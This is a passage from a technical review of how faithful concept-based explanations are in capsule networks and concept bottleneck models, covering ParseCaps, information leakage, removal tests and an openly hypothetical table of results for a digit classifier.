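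In the other test, they compared the weights that the attribute layers and the malignancy layer give to the same capsule coordinates. The average correlation was 0.62, or 0.54 when calculated from ranks. This suggests that the two tasks use overlapping information, but the information they use could still differ considerably. The network does not use the attribute layers when it classifies a new nodule, so they tested a part of the network that does not produce the displayed scores.

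In a study with six radiologists, Proto-Caps's explanations tended to improve diagnoses when the network was right and to mislead the radiologists when it was wrong. Gallée et al. suggest using Proto-Caps mainly in development and testing, and in clinical practice only to warn radiologists of diagnoses they may have missed.

### ParseCaps

*ParseCaps* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a capsule network that attaches names to single coordinates. For skin lesions, it uses seven concepts from dermatology, such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil. Each concept has its own capsule, which the network reduces to one coordinate of a "global capsule".

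One loss is the margin loss, applied to concepts instead of classes. Another is meant to bring the capsule close to a numerical representation of the concept's name. A softmax then turns the seven coordinates into activations between 0 and 1. From the description, the softmax seems to run across the concepts. If so, the activations must sum to 1, and three equally clear features in a lesion could each have an activation of at most a third.

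According to the paper, the last block of capsules feeds both the concept layer and a separate set of class capsules, which make the prediction. By this description, deleting the concept layer after training would not change any diagnosis. The displayed concept values are therefore not used in the decision, although they may describe the lesion correctly and learning them may have improved the shared layers.

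Geng and colleagues report a diagnostic accuracy of 97.53% on PH², which has 200 skin images, and 83.42% on Derm7pt, which has about 2,000. The PH² test set has 10% of the images, or 20, so each image accounts for five percentage points. Without the two concept losses, accuracy on PH² was 94.89%, a difference of about half an image. The figures may be averages over several runs, but the comparison is weak evidence that the concepts help.

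*ParseCaps* does not report accuracy for each concept. It reports an "explanation error", the distance between the predicted concepts and the labels, which fell from 4.02 to 0.98 with the concept losses added. The scale of this error is unclear, because 4.02 exceeds 2.65, the largest possible Euclidean distance between seven values from 0 to 1 and their labels. The preprint (Geng, Wang and Xu, 2024) also varied the weight of the reconstruction loss, and removing that loss lowered accuracy on brain scans from 99.38% to 98.32%. Neither version tests whether a concept affects the diagnosis.

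### Extra information under an attribute's name

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that improves its score for "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". A user who reads that value as a judgement about age would misunderstand the decision.

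*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the class in terms of mutual information. It occurs when

I(predicted concept; class) > I(true concept; class)

In X-Caps, for example, the spiculation capsule would leak if it contained more information about malignancy than the true spiculation score does. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a score for this difference and a similar score for the information that concepts contain about each other.

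A network can have a low leakage score even when its explanations are unfaithful. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one network scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept model, because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. ParseCaps's concepts could be free of leakage for the same reason.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) studied leakage in networks without capsules. It used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as beak shape. One of the networks, a concept embedding model, resembles X-Caps. It shows the user one score per concept but classifies the bird from a longer vector for each concept.

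The network classified the species correctly in 67.5% of test images. A simple classifier reached 52.2% when given only the concept scores and 68.6% when given the full vectors, so the scores lacked information that the network used. The same comparison would be easy to run on X-Caps by predicting malignancy once from the six lengths and once from all 96 coordinates.

To estimate how accurate a network could be if it used only the true concepts, Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on human annotations. The best reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas common concept models exceed 70%. They caution that 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and images contain finer evidence than yes-or-no labels. For lung nodules, the equivalent reference would be a classifier trained on the radiologists' attribute scores, which neither LaLonde and colleagues nor Gallée et al.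 report.

Training for concepts and classes together can increase the leakage. In a network that computed each concept from small patches of the photograph, joint training lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, but the accuracy of predicting species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%. X-Caps and Proto-Caps also train their attribute capsules on both the attributes and malignancy. Their attribute scores remain fairly accurate, but the capsule vectors could still contain extra information beyond those scores.

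Some leakage may be necessary when the named concepts do not cover everything that matters for the class. Leakage still makes the explanation incomplete, because the user doesn't see some of the reasons for the classification.

### Removing the part or concept

A removal test applies Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of erasure to a named part or concept. Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on the bird photographs by blurring the body part that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, blurring lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The network therefore used the blurred part to predict the species, even though the concept's score barely depended on whether that part was visible.

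*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) tests PCMNet, which finds parts of an object without part labels and compares them with typical examples from each class. The researchers left the concepts with the largest contributions out of the final calculation. The table gives the resulting drops, in percentage points, for PCMNet, two earlier prototype networks and a standard convolutional network.

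| Network | Cars, top concept removed | Cars, top five removed | Birds, top concept removed | Birds, top five removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMNet | 59.33 | 91.73 | 55.13 | 89.88 |
| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt version) | 10.83 | 95.66 | 5.13 | 92.83 |
| ProtoPNet | 9.30 | 80.12 | 9.36 | 75.50 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.54 | 6.61 | 2.43 | 5.73 |

Alehdaghi and colleagues call these figures drops in accuracy in one place and drops in confidence in another. Either way, the concepts at the top of PCMNet's list strongly affect its final layer's output. But a large drop also reflects how few concepts the network uses. When PCMNet used four parts instead of eight, removing the top concept produced a drop of 79.96 points on cars, but the size of that drop does not make the explanation more accurate.

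The test also provides little information about the image. When Alehdaghi and colleagues covered the image region around the strongest concept, PCMNet's accuracy stayed stable as long as the covered area was small. They see this as robustness, since other parts can compensate, but it could also mean that the concept's value depended on pixels outside the covered region.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) sets a stricter standard by comparing the contribution an explanation assigns to a part with the effect of removing that part. Its network divides an object into parts and processes each one without access to the rest of the image. It also computes a term for each pair of parts. The class score is the exact sum of the part and pair terms, so the explanation assigns each part a definite contribution.

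Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts from the image and ran the network again, because deleting a term from a sum always changes the total by exactly that term. On 200 bird photographs, the rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the actual effects was 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. The best of six earlier networks reached 0.34. In their comparison of successive versions of the network, they report 0.90 for the final version, which is still far above the earlier networks.

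They also measured how much of the evidence a network assigned to a part remained after they painted over that part with the image's average colour. Their network retained 5.9%, while five of the earlier networks retained between 66% and 86%. In those five, most of the evidence assigned to a wing, for instance, could come from elsewhere in the picture. Separating the parts lowered accuracy on the birds only slightly, to 91.9% from the 92.6% achieved when the parts could exchange information freely.

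The way a part is removed affects the result. When parts were blurred instead of replaced with the average colour, the new network retained 18.8%. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject removal tests for similar reasons. Setting a concept to zero may fail to delete it or may disturb other concepts, and the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be meaningless. They prefer to leave the input unchanged and check how well a simple linear rule can reproduce the network's output from the explanation.

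### The same test on a class capsule

Setting a coordinate of a class capsule to zero is a poor way to delete it. If the coordinate represents slant, zero may still encode a particular slant, such as upright. It is better to replace the coordinate with its average over images of the same class.

To measure the effect that the coordinate reading implies for each property, an experimenter could replace that property's coordinate with its class average before squashing, recalculate the capsule's length, and record how much its lead over the runner-up falls. The experimenter would then redraw the digit with an average value of the same property, such as average width, and run the new image through the whole network, including routing.

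The table gives invented results for a 3 whose closest competitor is 8.

| Property set to its average | Claimed fall in the lead | Fall after redrawing the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Size of the gap on the left | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Slant | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Stroke thickness | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The rank correlation here is 0.4. The explanation ranks width first, although changing the width hardly affects the decision. One digit with four properties is too small a sample to prove anything, so the test would have to cover many digits. It would also need a comparison with random directions in the class vector, because of the rotation argument.

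For X-Caps, deleting a capsule just before the final layer would be uninformative because that layer adds up the capsules' contributions. A better test would be to smooth a nodule's spikes in the scan and record the spiculation score, the other attribute scores and the malignancy rating. If the rating fell while the attribute scores stayed the same, the network would be using the spikes in a way the attribute scores don't show. If the spiculation score fell but the rating did not, the rating would not depend on spiculation for this nodule.

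The papers on X-Caps, Proto-Caps and ParseCaps do not report a test that compares a named property's claimed contribution with the effect of changing that property. Tawalbeh and Oramas did not test this in their path experiments either. Tomczyk and colleagues did not include a capsule network in their comparison.
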